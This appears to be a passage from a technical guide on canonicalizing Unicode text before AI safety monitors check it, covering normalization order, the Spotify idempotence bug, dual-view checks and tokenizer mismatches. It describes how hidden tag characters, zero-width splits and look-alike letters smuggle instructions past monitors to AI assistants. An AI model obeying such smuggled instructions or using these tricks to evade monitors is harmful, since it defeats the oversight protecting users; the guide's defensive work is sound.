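Removing directional marks may mislead a person who reads the cleaned copy. In one of the Consortium's examples, a line of Rust contains a Hebrew variable name followed by a left-to-right mark. Without the mark, the terminal would show parts of the line in a misleading order when the compiler quotes it in an error message.

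The second way is to keep the harmless controls. UTS #39 does this for the display name in an email address. It allows three simple marks but forbids the other nine controls because they can change the order of text outside the name. It also requires NFC and limits how many accents can appear in a row. This rule is probably the closest in the standard to what a monitor of ordinary messages needs.

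The third way, which Boucher suggests, is to rearrange the stored text to match the display. This repairs English text that was stored out of order and uses an override to display correctly. But Hebrew and Arabic are normally stored in a different order from the one displayed, and language models learn from the stored order, so rearranging an ordinary Arabic sentence would give the model its letters backwards.

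Display order can change the meaning of Arabic text. The Consortium gives the example of a string that seems to read "welcome", with badly joined letters, when a program forces its characters to run from left to right. Displayed properly, the same string reads "forbidden father". A safe version of the third method would therefore undo only the changes caused by controls and leave the letters' natural direction alone.

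### Why order matters

NFKC and confusables.txt disagree on 31 characters, so a developer has to choose which to apply first. The file maps a character by its shape, while NFKC maps it by its identity.

| Characters | Number | confusables.txt | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ), an old form of the letter s | 1 | f | s |
| Capital I in special styles, including the Roman numeral one | 16 | l | I |
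| Zero in special styles | 7 | o | 0 |
| One in special styles | 7 | l | 1 |

If NFKC runs first, "teſt" becomes "test", and the file's entry for the long s no longer applies. If folding runs first, "teſt" becomes "teft", which NFKC can't correct because f is already an ordinary letter.

paultendo at first described the 31 entries as wrong for any system that normalizes text, but later corrected this in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. Unicode's skeleton test uses NFD, which leaves all 31 characters in place, and in that test the entries correctly record what each character looks like.

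For a skeleton, the order of NFKC and the file's mappings matters only for the long s. The other 30 characters end up the same either way, because the file also maps the ordinary I and 1 to l and the ordinary 0 to O. But a monitor that folds prose must leave ordinary letters and digits alone, so the order matters for all 31. A mathematical 1, for example, becomes an ordinary 1 if NFKC is applied first and the letter l if the file's mappings are.

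Shill and Nandi folded before applying NFKC, but this caused no conflict because none of the 31 characters is in their small table. With a larger table, NFKC should normally come first. NFKC can also produce new letters that then need folding, as when it turns the ohm sign into a Greek omega.

Stripping also has to come before normalization, because deleting an invisible character can bring together a letter and an accent that combine, which leaves the text no longer in NFC. The same thing can happen when a program joins two NFC strings, if the second starts with an accent that combines with a letter at the end of the first.

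Folding can also make a final pass of NFC worthwhile, since a Latin letter that replaces a Cyrillic one may now combine with the accent after it into a single character. Whitespace collapsing belongs after NFKC, which turns no-break spaces into ordinary ones that the program can then merge.

For English prose, a sensible order is therefore to strip, apply NFKC, fold, apply NFC and collapse the spaces. If exponents or mathematical letters matter, NFC can replace NFKC, but the folding table must then cover any decorative letters that NFKC would have handled.

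### Idempotence and the Spotify bug

A function f is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Lowercasing and each of the four Unicode normalization forms are idempotent, meaning that applying any one of them twice gives the same result as applying it once. Spotify explained some years after its account takeovers that the function behind them was not idempotent.

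A user wrote on Spotify's support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum's manager challenged him to take over the manager's own account. Within minutes, that account had a new playlist and a new password.

Spotify explains the bug with the name "bigbird". An attacker could register the same name in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. The function turned this into "BIGBIRD" in ordinary capitals. No existing account had that canonical name, so Spotify accepted the registration.

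The attacker then asked for a new password. The function ran once on the raised capitals and again gave "BIGBIRD", so the email went to the attacker. But when the attacker used the link in the email, the function ran on that earlier result and changed "BIGBIRD" to "bigbird", so Spotify set the new password on the victim's account.

The function came from Twisted, a Python toolkit, and followed a draft specification that guaranteed idempotence only for characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. Neither Twisted nor Spotify checked whether the guarantee covered the characters they were processing.

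Spotify reopened registration after a few hours but accepted only names that the function left unchanged. For a permanent fix, its engineers ran the function on each new name, ran it again on the result, and rejected the name if the two outputs differed. They could easily find the handful of stolen accounts by looking for incorrect canonical names.

A monitor can have the same problem even if every step is idempotent. Suppose a program collapses repeated spaces and then strips invisible characters. If an invisible character separates two spaces, the first step doesn't merge them, and the second step removes the character and leaves two spaces in a row. Running the program again would merge them. If one part of a system cleans a text once and another part cleans it twice, they can end up with different strings.

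A developer can use Spotify's check here too, by running the whole sequence twice on a large sample of texts and looking for any that change the second time.

### Changes between Unicode versions

The Spotify bug also depended on the Python version. Twisted was originally safe because a component of Python 2.4 reported an error when given a character outside Unicode 3.2. Python 2.5 no longer reported that error, so a routine upgrade removed a protection that few people knew about.

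Unicode guarantees that a string normalizes to the same result in any two versions from 4.1 onward, as long as both include all its characters. Adding new ready-made letters doesn't change how old text normalizes. If the Consortium added a single character for Q with a caron (a small v-shaped accent), NFC would still store the Q and the accent separately.

The guarantee doesn't cover characters that a program is too old to recognize. The program leaves them unchanged, but a newer one may decompose or reorder them. For systems that need complete stability, the Consortium defines a stricter process that stops with an error at any unknown character. Python 2.4 had in effect done this for Spotify. But a monitor that rejected every message with a new emoji would be hard to use, so flagging unknown characters may be more practical than stopping.

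Folding has no such guarantee, and even the same copy of confusables.txt can give different results on two computers. The developer paultendo's filtered table, for example, depends on the version of the file and on the Unicode data built into the software that runs NFKC. A developer needs to record both and retest a classifier's threshold after changing either.

*Unicode Security Considerations* was once a standard reference, but the Unicode Consortium has not maintained it since 2014 and now warns that the document's recommendations may conflict with newer standards.

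### Reading the page as a picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) avoids many of these choices, because it needs neither a list of invisible characters nor a table of look-alikes.

The main drawbacks of OCR are that it is slower and makes errors. It has to draw each text and then recognize every letter, while stripping and folding only look up characters in a table. It can also misread text that nobody altered, as it did in the 2021 translation tests by Boucher and colleagues.

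OCR also requires judgement about language. A capital I and a lowercase l look the same in many fonts, so the software has to guess from the rest of the word. Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" pose the same problem. Software set up for English will probably output the Latin letter, which is right for "paypal" but wrong for a Russian word.

The image used for OCR may also differ from what the recipient saw. Di Cristofaro points out that companies draw their own versions of emojis, and a device that lacks a picture for a combined emoji shows its parts separately. OCR also misses hidden instructions, so it is most useful as a second reading of text meant for people, particularly when a folding table may be incomplete.

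### What cleaning can restore

Cleaning can restore a text exactly only if the original contained nothing that the cleaning changes. English text usually contains no zero-width spaces of its own, so deleting them usually does no damage. In Shill and Nandi's test, NFKC caused the few mismatches, so deleting the zero-width spaces alone would have restored all of these texts.

NFC is exact in a different sense. It always gives canonically equivalent texts the same form, but the result doesn't show which form the writer used. For example, the letter Å and the angstrom sign both become the letter Å. This is enough for comparing two texts, but not for reproducing a document byte for byte.

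Folding and whitespace collapsing are usually approximate. A developer can easily add a missing entry to a folding table, such as the Cyrillic capital I that Shill and Nandi's table lacked. But no table shows whether a Greek letter in an English text was a disguise or a symbol in a formula, and a program that merges spaces can't distinguish the double spaces the writer typed from any others.

The remaining cases need a judgement about language. A program has to identify the script to keep the right joiners, and for Tamil it also has to account for spelling. It has to use the surrounding sentence to decide whether "ѕсоре" is a disguised English word. The same code point for a raised 9 may be an exponent in one message and decoration in the next.

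## Where canonicalization belongs in a monitoring system

Cleaning can change what a text means, so a system may need to keep the raw text as well as a canonical copy. The developer has to decide which version the monitor checks, which the next reader receives, and which a human auditor sees. Most importantly, the monitor must check the version the next reader receives.

### Judging what is delivered

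One way to break the rule is to check the raw text and then deliver a canonical version. Programmers knew about this mistake long before language models. *CWE-180*, in MITRE's public list of software weaknesses, describes a program that should accept only file paths inside the folder /safe_dir/. It checks that the path starts with that name, then converts the path to canonical form. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the canonical path is "/", outside the permitted folder. The corrected program converts the path first, then checks and returns the converted path. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in robot control, where a filter checked the raw command while the robot followed the canonical one.

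The opposite mistake is to check the canonical text but deliver the raw text, so nothing examines the characters that cleaning removed. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an ordinary-looking email that contains an instruction, written in tag characters, to delete the whole inbox. A filter that stripped the tag characters only from its own copy would approve the email as harmless, and the AI assistant would still receive the instruction.

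When a person will read the text next, the monitor should evaluate it as it appears on the screen. In the phishing campaign of 2026, the canonical word "funding" was closer than the raw string to what recipients read. If an AI assistant also reads the email, the monitor has to evaluate both the raw and canonical versions.

For an email that an assistant will summarize, this suggests the following order:

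1. The system stores the email as received, deals with malformed data and extracts the text.
2. It makes a canonical copy and logs every code point that it removed or replaced, with its position.
3. The monitor checks each version that a later reader will receive.
4. The system delivers a version that the monitor has checked, without changing it again.
5. If a person investigates, the audit tool shows the raw text with its hidden characters made visible.

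The fourth step is easy to break by accident, because another component may decode or rewrite the text after the check. For this reason, MITRE warns developers not to decode the same input twice. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of weaknesses in systems that pass text between components, recommends treating any decoded or transformed text as untrusted until the system has checked it.

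### Malformed and hidden text on receipt

Some code points should never reach a monitor. In *RFC 9839*, an internet standard from August 2025, Bray and Hoffman call three groups "problematic" because they can't represent useful text: obsolete control codes, "noncharacters" that Unicode doesn't intend for exchange between programs, and surrogates, which the UTF-16 encoding uses in pairs to store a single rarer character. A program can reject text that contains them or replace them, ideally with the replacement character (U+FFFD). Silently deleting malformed parts of the text is a known security risk.

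AWS gives an example of the risk in Java, which stores each tag character as a pair of surrogates. If a tag character sits between two unmatched surrogates, deleting it can join them into a new tag character. A commonly suggested cleaning function misses the new character because it makes only one pass. AWS's version also deletes unmatched surrogates and repeats the process until the text stops changing. Replacing the tag character with a placeholder would have kept the surrogates apart.

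Placeholders work less well for ordinary invisible characters. A placeholder in the middle of "funding" would still split the word, so a keyword rule would miss it. Tag characters and zero-width spaces also aren't on Bray and Hoffman's list, since they are valid characters with legitimate uses. It therefore makes sense to replace malformed data with placeholders but delete well-formed invisible characters from the canonical copy.

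Web pages can also hide text without unusual code points, for example by placing it off-screen. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions hidden in web content, recommends removing such passages as well as normalizing characters. It warns that this may lower recall, so a search could miss some relevant material.

### Delivering clean text, rejecting it or checking both versions

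The simplest way to follow the main rule is to deliver the canonical text, so that the monitor and the next reader get the same string. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) provides some evidence that this protects the next reader. It tested several kinds of attack on a model that chooses between named options. Cleaning the input first cut the success rate of Unicode alterations from 36.2% to 2.3%. It made almost no difference to attacks that used misleading descriptions and decoys (13.2% before and 13.1% after), and attacks that flooded the input became slightly more successful. The developer of the cleaning step had seen the list of attack types beforehand, so cleaning may work less well against Unicode alterations that a developer hasn't anticipated.

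Any damage from the cleaning affects the next reader of the text. With AWS's code, the flags of England, Scotland and Wales may reach the model as plain black flags, which is a minor loss for most businesses. Damage is more serious if an agent edits a Persian document and saves the cleaned text over the original.

Rejecting the input avoids this kind of damage but blocks the whole message. AWS also describes a setting in its Guardrails product that blocks prompts and answers containing tag characters. The setting can't clean a text and pass it on, and AWS advises customers to test it on their normal traffic for false alarms, which could include messages with a Welsh flag.

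The third option is to check both versions, which Schwarz calls a dual-view check and includes in a list of possible remedies. If t is the raw text, C(t) its canonical form, M the monitor's score and θ the threshold, the system flags the text when

max(M(t), M(C(t))) ≥ θ

The system can then deliver the text unchanged. But a harmless text has two chances to cause a false alarm. If each check alone flags 1% of harmless texts, the two together flag between 1% and 2%.

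For English, checking both the original and the cleaned text should add little computation. If cleaning doesn't change the text, both scores are the same and the system can skip the second check. The small table in *Attacking Only Half the Data* changed 3% of ordinary documents, so a monitor using it would need about 1.03 checks per text. The same table would change nearly every Russian text and so almost double the number of checks.

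Delivering canonical text is therefore reasonable for an English-only assistant that only answers questions. A dual-view check is better for a multilingual service or an agent that edits files, provided the monitor can interpret the raw text at least as well as the next reader.

### Matching tokenizers

The monitor and the model may tokenize the same string differently. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer removes or replaces zero-width characters, while GPT-4o's keeps them. A monitor that uses BERT's tokenizer could therefore receive the raw text but evaluate a partly cleaned version, breaking the main rule without anyone noticing.

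Schwarz recommends tokenizer parity tests, which compare how different components process the same text. In the simplest version, a developer runs a set of texts with unusual characters through the model's tokenizer and the monitor's, turns the tokens back into text and compares the results. If a character survives in the model's text but not in the monitor's, the monitor can't evaluate it.

The monitor needs to receive every character that the model receives, but the two tokenizers don't have to produce identical tokens. Some variety is useful because classifiers with the same tokenizer and similar training are more likely to make the same mistakes. A separate rule could also run before the monitor's tokenizer and check for the characters it removes.

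### The difference as a signal

Comparing the raw and canonical versions also shows how much the cleaning changed, which a classifier can use as evidence. In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) built a detector of AI-written text that does this by cleaning a copy of the text and measuring how much it differs from the original.

One of its measures is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The distance between "funding" and the version with a tag space is 1. Other measures compare the two texts' vocabulary, word order and meaning. The classifier receives these numbers together with the tokens of the raw text and learns what they indicate.

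Teja and colleagues compared this detector with one that used the same language model, ModernBERT, but had only trained on altered examples. The table shows the share of machine texts each caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Alteration | Training on altered examples | Difference as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 51.2% | 85.4% |

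The large gain for look-alike letters is plausible, because cleaning changes such a text in many places. The gain for paraphrasing is harder to explain. Cleaning can't undo a paraphrase, so the text should be nearly the same before and after cleaning, and comparing the two versions should provide little information.

There are two other reasons for caution. The collection had only 1,087 human texts, and a tenth of it was set aside for testing, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about one human text was wrongly flagged. The first detector's training set also included altered machine texts but no altered human ones. If the new detector learned from the same set, it may treat any difference as a sign of machine writing, even when a person's text picked up the characters by accident.

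The size of the difference also doesn't indicate its cause. Deleting the non-joiner from a correctly spelled Persian word gives a Levenshtein distance of 1, the same as for the disguised "funding". The log of removed characters is more informative because it shows each removed character and the letters on either side. As in email filtering, a tag character outside a flag emoji is much stronger evidence than a soft hyphen.

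### Cleaning at use and cleaning the training data

A developer can canonicalize a classifier's training texts, the texts it later classifies, both, or neither. *DeBERTa-ConPara* tested all four combinations on the RAID collection of human and machine texts. The table gives the share of machine texts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Training texts | Texts at use | Unaltered texts | All texts, including altered ones |
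|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Canonical | 96.98% | 96.57% |
| Canonical | Canonical | 95.44% | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17% | 93.78% |
| Canonical | Raw | 95.28% | 79.48% |

The detector performed worst when it was trained on canonical text and then used on raw text, catching only 11.05% of texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. The best combination caught nearly all of both. Canonicalizing texts before running the detector raised the overall detection rate whichever way it had been trained.

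Cleaning the training data removed useful examples. Changing the altered letters back to normal made many altered texts identical to their originals, so the usual deduplication discarded them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%.

The gap of about two points between the first two rows is weak evidence, though, because each combination was run only once, and three runs of another setup that differed only in their random starting point varied by 10.68 points. The much larger drop in the last row is more convincing. A classifier trained on canonical text should also receive canonical text in use, and one that performs dual-view checks should be trained on raw text, because it will have to judge raw text too.

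Training on raw data also gives some protection when the cleaning misses a character, as the third row suggests. All these results are for English. The cleaning step deletes every character in Unicode's "Format" category, including the joiners, so other languages would need a different cleaning step.

### Hidden characters in transcripts

A human auditor who opens a transcript in an ordinary program may not see the characters that triggered an alert. Schwarz recommends visible escapes, which replace each hidden character with a code in ordinary letters and digits. Microsoft's example then becomes fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding, and the auditor can see where the word was split.

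Escapes can mislead an auditor if they also remove a character's effect on the display. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of an Arabic string that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" and contains two direction controls. If a program shows markers for the controls but no longer applies them, the string appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

The Consortium therefore advises programs to mark invisible characters while keeping their effect. Its guidance is for code editors, but most of it would suit transcripts too. For a non-joiner, it suggests a thin vertical bar over the text, preferably hidden where the character is used normally. It recommends more prominent marks for direction controls, preferably their standard abbreviations, such as RLI, because code point numbers are harder to read. An auditor could read this view and switch to the escaped version to check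 the stored order.

The main rule also applies to human approval, since a person should see a faithful version of what the system will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents an approval system for AI agents that ask permission before sending an email or making a payment. Software outside the agent's control turns the proposed action into a standard record, shows the approver a card based on that record, and carries out only the recorded action. The card shows unprintable characters as escapes, with a warning.

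Fifteen language models acted as approvers. They caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's own description of each action, and 98% when shown the card. They also refused 16% of harmless actions designed to look suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. In one test, an email secretly copied in an extra recipient. All 15 models approved it when shown the agent's description, which left out the recipient, and refused it when shown the card. These results support showing the approver the real action, but they don't measure the effect of the escapes, and no people took part.

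### Blocking or flagging

Blocking is safest for input that has no legitimate use in the system, such as malformed data or, in many business systems, tag characters outside the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. Blocking most other unusual characters would often affect people writing in Persian, Hindi or Russian. Flagging these characters is better if it leads to a second automated check rather than a refusal, because a false alarm then does little harm, while a block would stop legitimate work.

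Context can reduce false alarms. For instance, a check that follows the Unicode Consortium's rule for joiners would accept a non-joiner in a Persian word that needs it but warn about one between the V and the e of "Version".

The Consortium takes a similar approach to mixed alphabets in program names. A Russian programmer might use the name HTTPЗапрос ("HTTP request"), where the change of script is easy to see. The name Строкa is more suspicious because it looks entirely Cyrillic but ends in a Latin a. The Consortium's test flags a mixed-script part of a name only if that part could pass for a string in one script. A monitor could apply the same test to prose, though it would still miss words written wholly in look-alikes.

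### Speed and regression tests

Cleaning the text takes little time. *DeBERTa-ConPara* says its cleaning step has "negligible overhead", and developers can add such a step to an existing detector without retraining it. Running the monitor a second time is likely to add more overhead, especially if the monitor is a large language model.

Developers should repeat their tests whenever they change the cleaning rules, the tokenizer or the Unicode version. One public tool for testing language models, garak, includes tests based on the four types of alteration in *Bad Characters*. These tests check whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so a developer testing a monitor would also have to compare its verdicts on the plain and altered texts.

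Good results on familiar alterations may not carry over to new ones. In *Antares-Smaug*, a cleaning step cut the success rate of the attacks it was designed for by 82%, but cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks by only 26%. Those attacks used ordinary sentences, not unusual characters, but the same could happen with a folding table that covers only the look-alikes its author knew about. Developers should therefore use some alterations only for testing, not for design. They should also test harmless messages in each language the service supports, because they can't tell from English examples how often a new rule would block a Persian speaker.
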